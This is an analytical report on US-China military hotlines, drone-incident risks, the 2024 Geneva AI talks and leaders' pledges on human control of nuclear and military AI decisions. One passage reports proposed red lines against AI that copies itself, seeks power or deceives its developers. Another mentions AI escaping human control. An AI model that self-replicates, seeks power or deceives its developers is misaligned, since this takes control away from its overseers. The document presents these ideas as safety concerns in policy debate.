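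The memorandum has made slow progress. Kommersant's *SCMP: США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум* reports that Beijing is keen to sign, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, according to the Chinese readout cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. They did not announce any signing of the memorandum.

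On 3 December the two sides were still working on the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Washington had reportedly been preparing visits to China by Hegseth and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy. Paparo might also go, which would be the first visit there by a US commander for the region since 2015. Neither government had confirmed any of these trips.

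The September agreement has therefore led to more meetings, but ten weeks later it has not produced a new procedure that an officer could use in an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact could make stability between the two countries more durable. Whether it does depends on what the memorandum contains. The experts cited by Kommersant consider the existing arrangements adequate for accidental collisions but not for a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

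### Who answered in 2001 and 2023

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24.

The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. American officials called their Chinese contacts, but about twelve hours passed before a senior official, an assistant foreign minister, met Prueher. Diplomats then negotiated for days, and China released the crew after the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance.

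The maritime agreement was three years old by then, but officers used it only months later, to discuss how to avoid another collision. The defence telephone link did not exist yet, and it might not have helped much, because the Americans already had people to call. Chinese officials probably stayed silent because none of them wanted to speak before the leadership had decided what had happened and what to demand.

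The second crisis began when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, and Beijing called it a civilian weather airship that had drifted off course. A US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Austin immediately requested a secure call with Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, and China declined. Its defence ministry said five days later that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

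In 2001 Chinese officials were probably not ready to talk, whereas in 2023 the ministry refused and gave its reason in public. Governments can in principle prepare for a delay like the one in 2001 by deciding in advance which officer may answer and what he may say until his leaders agree on a position. No procedure can solve the problem of a government that refuses to use it.

China was more responsive in the autumn of 2020, when it had reason to fear an attack. Rumours, which the South China Morning Post calls unfounded, were circulating that the Trump administration planned to strike Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea. The newspaper reports that the new working group met during this tension. Li Zuocheng also took a call on 30 October from his US counterpart, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, who assured him that no attack was coming. Beijing wanted information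 that only the Americans could give it, while in 2023 a conversation would mainly have let Washington explain why it had shot down a Chinese aircraft.

These three cases suggest that China answers when it expects to gain from the call. They are too few to establish a rule, and China may have answered other calls that neither side made public. But they are a reason not to assume that a new hotline would work in the first hours of a crisis, when it would matter most.

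### Why Washington and Beijing value channels differently

American officials usually describe military channels as a safety measure that rivals need most when relations are bad. In June 2023, while China was refusing to meet him, Austin called open lines of communication "essential" (Yeo, 2023, *Austin seeks meeting with China, says 'right time to talk is now'*). In May 2026, Hegseth similarly said that open channels reduce the risk of miscalculation and do not mean that either side is surrendering, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru.

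Beijing treats the channels as part of the political relationship. On 10 October 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that diplomacy between the two presidents steers military ties. On this view, military contact results from good relations, and continuing it after a serious insult would suggest that the insult did not matter. That explains why China cancelled talks after Pelosi's visit, even though the risk of an accident was rising.

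China also objects to the patrols that lead to these encounters. The United States regularly flies surveillance missions near China's coast and sends warships through waters where it says everyone has freedom of navigation. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reports that after the maritime talks of May 2026, the Chinese military praised communication between the two forces and condemned "close-in reconnaissance" in the same statement. Li Shangfu was blunter in Singapore in 2023, saying that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

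If rules and hotlines make patrols safer, the United States can carry out more of them at less risk. A Chinese officer might therefore see these measures as encouraging patrols that China objects to. Agreeing on how to behave during a patrol could also look like accepting that the patrol is legitimate.

The argument has some force, since danger probably deters some missions. But the United States flew these missions for decades before most of the channels existed, and it kept flying them after China cancelled the talks in 2022. There is little sign that cutting contact reduces the missions. China also bears part of the risk, and the only person killed in the 2001 collision was a Chinese pilot.

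In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. US officials said that such intercepts became less frequent after the two presidents met at Woodside. The restored talks may have helped, but the maritime meetings did not resume until April 2024. A simpler explanation is that Xi wanted calmer relations and Chinese pilots received orders to keep their distance, which would support Beijing's view that politics comes first.

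Washington is also less consistent than its officials suggest. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese bases in the South China Sea, and it kept its sanctions on Li even though they gave Beijing a reason not to meet. According to the US Department of War, the American delegation in December 2025 also explained that military communication helps reinforce Trump's effort to build respectful relations with China, a position fairly close to China's.

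In autumn 2026 Beijing was pressing for a new memorandum while American agencies hesitated. This does not necessarily mean that China now accepts the safety argument, because relations between the presidents were unusually warm, and a memorandum signed then would also fit Beijing's view that channels are a product of good relations. China's conduct in the first serious dispute over Taiwan would be a better test. World Journal similarly argues that the memorandum matters only if commanders are allowed to use it in practice when aircraft or ships meet.

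### Do the 2014 rules cover uncrewed craft?

In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum containing the "Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters". The first version covered encounters between ships, and an annex on aircraft followed in September 2015. Under the rules, which draw on international regulations for preventing collisions, crews should keep a safe distance, communicate by radio and avoid dangerous manoeuvres. Under the air annex, aircrew should also avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures. The ministries signed a second memorandum at the same time, on notifying each other of major military activities.

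Whether the rules protect uncrewed craft is unsettled. Lawyers can argue that an air force's drone is a military aircraft like any other. The case is less clear at sea, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, and it is disputed whether an uncrewed vessel can qualify. The 2014 memorandum uses the broader category of military vessel, which might avoid that problem.

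Even if the rules do apply, an uncrewed craft could not easily follow all of them. The rules on gestures and language were plainly written for people. A remote pilot can still keep a safe distance and may be able to talk by radio through the aircraft. An autonomous craft can do only what its software allows, so it might keep a safe distance but be unable to answer an unexpected radio call or explain why it has turned.

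The two armed forces review the rules every year and could use a review to settle the question. They reviewed the rules at both maritime meetings in 2026, but the Global Times and Anadolu accounts do not mention uncrewed craft. Officers may have discussed the subject privately. The simplest improvement would be to add a sentence confirming that the rules apply to all military craft, crewed or not, and that the state operating a craft is responsible for its behaviour.

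### A collision between two drones

Suppose an American surveillance drone is flying over the South China Sea and a Chinese drone approaches to escort it away. Both have software that can steer without an operator. Each side's engineers have programmed their drone to hold its course unless a collision is very close, because they expect the other aircraft to give way.

The drones fly towards each other at 100 metres per second each, so the gap shrinks by 200 metres every second. These numbers are invented but realistic. A remote operator needs about one second to receive the picture, five to understand it and decide, and one for the command to reach the drone. In those seven seconds the drones come 1,400 metres closer. If they detect each other at 1,000 metres, they collide after five seconds, before the operator's command arrives. None of the six channels can help at this stage, because no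 one can arrange a telephone call in five seconds.

Both command centres' screens go dark, and each has to consider whether the cause was a collision, a missile, electronic jamming, a cyberattack or a software fault. In 2001 the American crew survived and could describe what had happened, as could the pilot of a second Chinese fighter. Here there are only recordings, and each side holds half of them. Neither will want to share its half, because that would reveal how well its sensors work.

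When American officers call their Chinese counterparts after a drone collision, the Chinese will first want to know whether someone ordered the drone to fly into theirs. A commander can ask the pilot of a crewed aircraft or check his orders, but engineers may have to study an autonomous drone's software for weeks, and they may never find a full explanation if a neural network steered it. An honest officer might have to say he does not know, and a suspicious listener could easily take that for a lie.

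Meanwhile both navies send ships to recover the wreckage, and two crewed ships racing to reach it could cause a more dangerous incident than the collision. China has taken American equipment before. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an uncrewed underwater glider that the US Navy was using near the Philippines, and returned it five days later.

When a collision destroys only a drone, however, nobody dies, and the crisis is easier to contain. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Austin spoke to his Russian counterpart the next day, although Russia was at war with a country the United States was arming. The incident did not escalate. But if losing a drone has such limited consequences, both sides may send more of them and fly them closer together, so collisions could become more common.

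A collision is more dangerous if the drones are armed or fly in groups. Other Chinese drones nearby might be programmed to defend the group, and if their software classified the collision as an attack, they would fire before anyone in Beijing or Washington knew that something had gone wrong. The commanders would face an exchange of fire from the start, and neither could rule out that the other had ordered it.

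The existing channels could still be useful after the first minute of an incident. A theatre commander can tell his counterpart that he did not order a collision, that he has pulled back his other drones, and where his ships are searching, all without understanding the software. The officer who answers needs permission to listen and to give the same information in return. The two sides could agree on these messages at a maritime meeting or in the unfinished memorandum. Some analysts also favour a separate agreement on incidents between autonomous craft.

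## The Geneva meeting on AI risks, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that experts from both governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the first official talks on AI between the two countries. They reached no agreement, and no second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks again by May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China.

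### Who met and what they planned to discuss

The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the meeting, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a hotel, according to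 The Japan Times (2024).

Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they wanted to discuss the technical risks of AI, each country's own rules, principles of AI safety and the role of international governance. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* reports that they ruled out a joint statement, joint research and any negotiation over "technology protection policies", which include export controls on advanced chips. Election interference was not specifically on the agenda. The officials would not say whether AI in nuclear command and control would come up, but it evidently did, since The Japan Times reports that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

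China described the agenda slightly differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item could include export controls. The Americans had also said they would listen to China's concerns, so Beijing could complain about the controls but not negotiate over them.

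Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. The American officials compared the talks to civilian work on AI safety, such as the declaration from Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and did not mention the Political Declaration. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither the participants nor the published agenda fits that description.

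### The two readouts

Each government published its own readout the next day. The White House released *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). The Chinese foreign ministry posted its readout on social media, and Geopolitechs translated it.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
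| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN should lead |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | US restrictions on China and pressure on its AI sector |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | No mention |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

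Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. *Striking a Balance* (The Diplomat, 2024) points out that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. Before the meeting, however, an American official had told reporters that Beijing was deploying AI in civilian, military and security work in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies (South China Morning Post, 2024).

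Apart from repeating the commitment from Woodside, the Chinese readout reports only one point of agreement, that AI brings both opportunities and risks. It also calls the talks the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implies that China expected more, but neither readout gives a date for a second.

### Why no second round followed

Former officials and analysts usually blame mismatched delegations, export controls, the US election or a difference in aims. These explanations overlap, but some explain why the meeting went badly rather than why there wasn't another.

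Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not prepared it properly, so each side arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the result. Hass had left government years earlier, so his account is second-hand. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) adds that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

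The readouts support only part of Singer's account. China's delegation included officials from the ministries and agencies for science, industry and the internet, although they may have been generalists. The mismatch is clearer among the delegations' leaders, because Yang managed relations with a region while Chhabra and Center managed technology policy. This could easily have pushed the conversation towards politics. But the mismatch does not explain why there was no second meeting, because either government could have sent different people to one.

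*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, gives the fullest account from participants. Four attendees said that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The sources are anonymous and the article mostly presents the American view, but the account is consistent with the Chinese readout. Singer also writes that the United States rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024. China therefore had little to gain on the subject it cared about most. Yet Washington had introduced its main controls in October 2022, before China agreed to the talks, and they were still in force when Xi joined Biden's statement on nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. The controls made talks less attractive to Beijing but did not rule out an agreement.

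The US election left little time for another meeting. The two governments had taken six months to get from Woodside to Geneva, and another six months would have taken them to mid-November 2024, after Donald Trump had won. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Their apparent lack of interest helps explain the gap in 2025. The election is a less convincing explanation for the summer of 2024, since the Lima statement shows that Beijing was willing to make an agreement on AI even with a president about to leave office.

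Sullivan believed that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted to cooperate on AI but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. In his view, Chinese officials found the danger of losing control over very advanced AI "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how China was using the technology. He also said they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in such AI or as unaware of its risks as it claimed. If he is right, Chinese officials may have played down the risks partly to steer the talks towards chips. Either way, the Americans wanted to discuss the risks without making concessions, while the Chinese wanted a concession that the Americans had already refused. A second meeting on the same terms would probably have had the same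 result, and the election ended the chance to change them.

The Geneva meeting may still have been of some use. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that it produced no significant results but says that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The newsletter on AI safety in China goes further and credits the meeting with the Lima statement. That is probably too much credit, because Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it had begun before the Geneva meeting.

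### Two UN resolutions on civilian AI

The two countries agreed more easily at the UN General Assembly in New York. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a China-led resolution on helping developing countries build their ability to use AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

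An American official told Breaking Defense that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the March text. But the diplomats had a draft they could amend until both sides found it acceptable, while in Geneva they had only opposing complaints to discuss.

Agreement was also easier because both resolutions are non-binding and leave out military AI, so neither government had to discuss its weapons. Neither resolution required China to withhold an AI model or the United States to sell chips. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, the Chinese resolution supports a "non-discriminatory" environment for developing AI. China could cite that phrase when criticising export controls, but the United States could accept it without lifting any.

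Both governments were also competing for the support of developing countries, which would have resented a vote against a resolution meant to help them. The same commentary argues that the United States and China wanted the rest of the world to see them talking and would give "lip service" to dialogue despite their rivalry. Supporting a UN resolution was an easy way to do that.

The March resolution agreed in New York did little to advance the talks in Geneva. The American readout repeats the resolution's phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and its reference to sustainable development. China had already accepted this language, but it did not settle which risks the two governments should address or what either should do about them.

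### Unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI for years in Track 2 dialogues, where participants, many of them former officials, do not represent their governments. They can try out ideas that a government can later adopt or disown.

Brookings and CISS, the centre at Tsinghua University, began one such dialogue in about 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva meeting, reports that the group had by then agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the law of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. At its ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the group discussed the first six entries in a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The experts compared their governments' published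 definitions so that each side would at least know what the other meant, but did not try to write common ones.

American and Chinese experts also met in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill a pilot from another. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon could show how it had been tested. They then drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

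The discussions were sometimes unfriendly. When the group talked about acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". An American who was there thought the official might have been joking.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, and concentrate on the most advanced civilian systems. Participants first met in Britain in October 2023 and called on governments to coordinate on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI, under which no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers. In Venice that September they called on countries to prepare together for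 AI emergencies.

There is little evidence that any of these groups influenced governments, and most of it comes from people who took part. One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the agenda at Woodside without Track 2 dialogues, because officials needed time to become comfortable with a complicated subject. This is plausible, and the American members also met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to brief them afterwards. Their ideas therefore reached the government, but it is harder to tell whether officials used them.

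The Brookings-Tsinghua group's experts agreed on human control of nuclear decisions months before Biden and Xi did, so the group seems to have a better claim to have influenced them. But human control was already US policy, so the group's main contribution could only have been to make Beijing more comfortable with endorsing it. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments.

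The scientists' red lines seem to have had little immediate effect on Chinese diplomacy. Prominent Chinese researchers had warned in Beijing about AI systems that escape human control. Yet two months later in Geneva, according to the Americans, Chinese officials treated this danger as theoretical.

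## Leaders' statements on human control: Lima 2024 and Shenzhen 2026

Biden and Xi made the first joint US-Chinese commitment on AI and nuclear weapons on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva meeting, when they met in Lima during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC). Two years later, Trump and Xi met at another APEC summit, in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Bessent then announced an understanding about military decisions in general. This understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, which both governments published, but the public knows of it mainly from a television interview.

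### The Lima statement

The White House wrote in its readout that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry included the same commitment in its readout, in similar terms. The two readouts of the Geneva talks had hardly overlapped, so officials had probably agreed on this wording before the presidents met.

According to the White House, the leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The text echoes earlier language from both governments. China had used "prudent and responsible" at the military AI summits, and the nuclear sentence resembles a commitment the Pentagon made in 2022.

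Sullivan said the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Shortly before the Woodside summit of November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi would make a pledge there about AI and the control of nuclear warheads, but they did not. In July 2024 China suspended official nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. That September it did not join the Seoul blueprint, which had a broader nuclear clause. China accepted the Lima sentence while refusing most other discussion of nuclear weapons with the United States.

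Neither government has explained what made the agreement possible. The narrow wording probably helped. China had no evident wish to let software launch its missiles, and the sentence does not affect the size of its arsenal, which Washington had long wanted to discuss.

### What the Lima wording leaves out

The Lima statement covers only a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. Before that decision, sensors detect something, officers or software judge whether it is an attack, and planners offer the leader a set of responses. If the leader orders one, crews pass on the order and launch the weapons, which then have to reach their targets.

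Early warning comes before that decision, so a government could let AI analyse satellite images and warn of incoming missiles, and still truthfully say that a person decides what to do. The same applies to targeting advice, where software could rank the possible responses and estimate the deaths from each. A president with a few minutes to choose might simply take the top-ranked one.

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and delivery comes after that decision. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to cross an ocean without a crew. If China or the United States built a similar weapon, it could steer itself to a target after a presidential order without breaching the Lima wording. It could probably also patrol for weeks with a warhead on board, since nobody would yet have decided to use it.

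The phrase "human control" is also unclear about timing. A leader could switch on a system that launches missiles by itself if it detects nuclear explosions on home soil and loses contact with the capital. The leader would then have made the decision in advance, without knowing the circumstances. The word "maintain" suggests that control should last until the launch, though a government that wanted such a system could dispute this.

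In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear clause that the United States dropped from the Political Declaration in 2023 would also have covered warning systems and launch procedures, which were harder to accept.

### How the Shenzhen understanding became public

Trump and Xi met on the afternoon of 19 November 2026, and China published its account within hours. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention armed forces or weapons in this account. Xinhua presents the sentence on AI as Xi's own statement, separate from what the two sides agreed, such as drawing up an action plan for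 relations.

Xinhua's longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (roughly, "Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. He mentioned it alongside farm products and energy. This version does not refer to military AI either.

Bessent made the claim about military decisions in a CNBC interview on 20 November, after returning from the trip. He leads the administration's relations with China and had already discussed the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the Bloomberg report in Mint. He was well placed to know about the talks, but he does not command forces or write the Pentagon's rules.

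The White House published a fact sheet about the trip the same day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). The following week, however, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen's TechRadar article *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work.

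China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong. The Chinese readout also omitted the trade truce, rare-earth minerals and chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), an analysis on the news site bdnews24. Xi may well have agreed in conversation that people should make military decisions, which is close to what Chinese diplomats say at the UN. But Beijing published a specific commitment after Lima, and the absence of one after Shenzhen suggests that the two sides had not settled on a text.

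Xi's published sentence was not new either. In the summer of 2026 he had said AI should be "always under human control", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He was then calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so he seems to have meant AI in general. The Chinese readout is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

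### What Trump meant by "joint guardrails"

Trump described the result differently. At a press conference on 20 November, he said of himself and Xi that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He worried that the technology might be "too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how the two countries would apply them.

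The previous day Trump had told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays Reuters. The two presidents seem to have agreed that there should be limits but put off deciding what they would be.

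Even this was a change for Trump. On 24 September, just before his Washington summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (Naharnet, 2026). KJZZ connects his new position with a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. Those outages were a civilian problem, so the guardrails could easily concern hackers or runaway software rather than weapons.

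On 19 November, hours before he met Xi, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules made by many countries but would accept a private arrangement with China. According to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, he said there was "no third place" in the AI race, and he still wanted the United States to win it. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concluded that Washington hopes to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

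The understanding Bessent described may be the same thing as Trump's guardrails, or it may be one of several guardrails. Either way, the only wording on military AI comes from Bessent.

### Two thresholds in one sentence

Bessent told CNBC that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times.

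"Any military decisions" is a very low threshold that covers shooting down a single drone as well as launching an invasion. "Major military actions" is a much higher threshold, and a government that applied it could leave smaller actions to machines. Reuters began its report with human involvement in military decisions, while Bloomberg began with a ban on autonomous "major military actions".

Bessent may have mentioned major actions only as the most important example, in which case people would have to be involved in everything. Or he may have been correcting himself, so that the rule applies only to major actions. A more sensible policy would require some human supervision of all military AI and a person's direct approval before any major operation. But he did not say this, and nobody has published what the two presidents said to each other.

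The Pentagon could accept the "major actions" version most easily. American ships have for decades carried guns that can fire automatically. If "any military decisions" meant that a person must approve every shot, the Navy would have to give up a mode of defence it relies on, and a treasury secretary would not normally announce such a change.

The terms "involved" and "major" in Bessent's account also need definitions. A person could be "involved" by approving an attack, by watching it with the ability to stop it, or by having turned the system on that morning. A "major" operation could be one that uses many forces, kills many people or risks starting a war, and an operation may meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

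### Four hard cases

The table compares what each wording would permit. For Bessent's interview it treats the two thresholds separately.

| Case | Lima statement | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic missile defence | Does not apply | Permits it only if switching the system on counts as involvement | Permits it |
| A target list that an officer approves in seconds | Does not apply to conventional strikes | Permits it | Permits it |
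| An AI early-warning alert | Permits it if a person decides on any nuclear response | Permits it if a person decides on the response | Permits it |
| An autonomous cyber operation | Does not apply, except to a decision to use nuclear weapons | Permits it only if the order to start counts as involvement | Depends on the damage |

Because the Earth curves, a ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away. A missile moving at 900 metres per second covers that distance in 28 seconds. If the ship's last defence is a gun with a range of 2 kilometres, the gun has about two seconds to hit the missile. Guns such as the American Phalanx therefore have an automatic mode in which they find, track and shoot at a target without waiting for a sailor.

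This gun breaks the "any military decisions" rule if "involved" means approving each shot, but complies if it is enough that an officer turned it on and can turn it off. The "major military actions" rule almost certainly allows it, because one ship's defence against one missile is not a major operation. But even a small defensive act could start a serious crisis if the gun mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile, so the size of a machine's action is a poor guide to the harm it may do.

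Suppose software proposes 120 buildings as targets for an air campaign and an officer has 20 minutes to approve them, or ten seconds each. In that time the officer can check that an address is not on an official list of hospitals, but not whether the intelligence is right. A person still approves every target and another person orders the campaign, so both of Bessent's thresholds allow it.

This is the most troubling result in the table because the bombing could be large and involve almost no human judgment. People have made mistakes under short deadlines before. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's system in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew decided to fire and shot down the jet, killing both airmen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make,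 commanders under wartime pressure could rely on machines' recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their opponents.

In September the United States and Russia had removed a requirement for human checks on such targets from the draft CCW report. The requirement would still have allowed a ten-second check, but would have given other governments a basis for asking what the check involved.

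In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not think an American attack would begin with so few. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had set off the alarm. All the wordings would allow an AI version of this early-warning system, because an alert is information and people would still decide how to respond.

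The value of that human decision depends on what the person knows about the software. In a hypothetical case, a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over a thousand years, the system would produce about 100 false alarms and one correct warning, so each alert would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who knew only that the software was "99 per cent accurate" could think an alert was almost certainly real. Real attacks are so rare that even a very good system would give mostly false alarms.

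The alert could also automatically trigger other steps, such as sending bombers into the air or moving missile launchers out of their bases. The Lima statement would not forbid software from doing this, because nobody would have used a nuclear weapon. Bessent's account is stricter because it would require a person to be involved, at least if "major military actions" includes preparing nuclear forces.

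In a cyber operation, an autonomous program could enter a foreign network, look for weak points and choose which machines to disable, making thousands of choices after one order to begin. As with the ship's gun, whether this breaks the "any military decisions" rule depends on whether that order gives humans enough control over the choices that follow.

The "major military actions" rule is harder to apply, because people may not know in advance whether an operation will be major. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. An officer could launch an autonomous version in the honest belief that the operation was limited, and it could become major within hours.

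The word "military" would also exclude many cyber operations, because intelligence agencies or private contractors carry them out. In the same interview, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, but he did not say whether the understanding covered such attacks.

Some of these cases are clearer under China's own rule that people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. A ship's gun with a working off switch would meet the rule, but a cyber program that nobody could recall would not, if China counted it as a weapon. The ten-second target list would still meet it, since the officer could stop at any point.

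### The declaration with Russia

Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first summit of the three countries. Their four-point declaration appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Three points concern UN reform, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

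The declaration does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to, since two of the three presidents had discussed AI that day and Russia has never joined the Lima statement. The omission is only weak evidence of disagreement, because the text is very short and leaves out most nuclear subjects, including warhead limits. Russia and the United States both voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025, so they may not have wanted to reopen the subject. The promised dialogue is broad enough to include it later.

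It is unclear when or whether that dialogue will start. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that the leaders set no date and that Putin acknowledged the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact.

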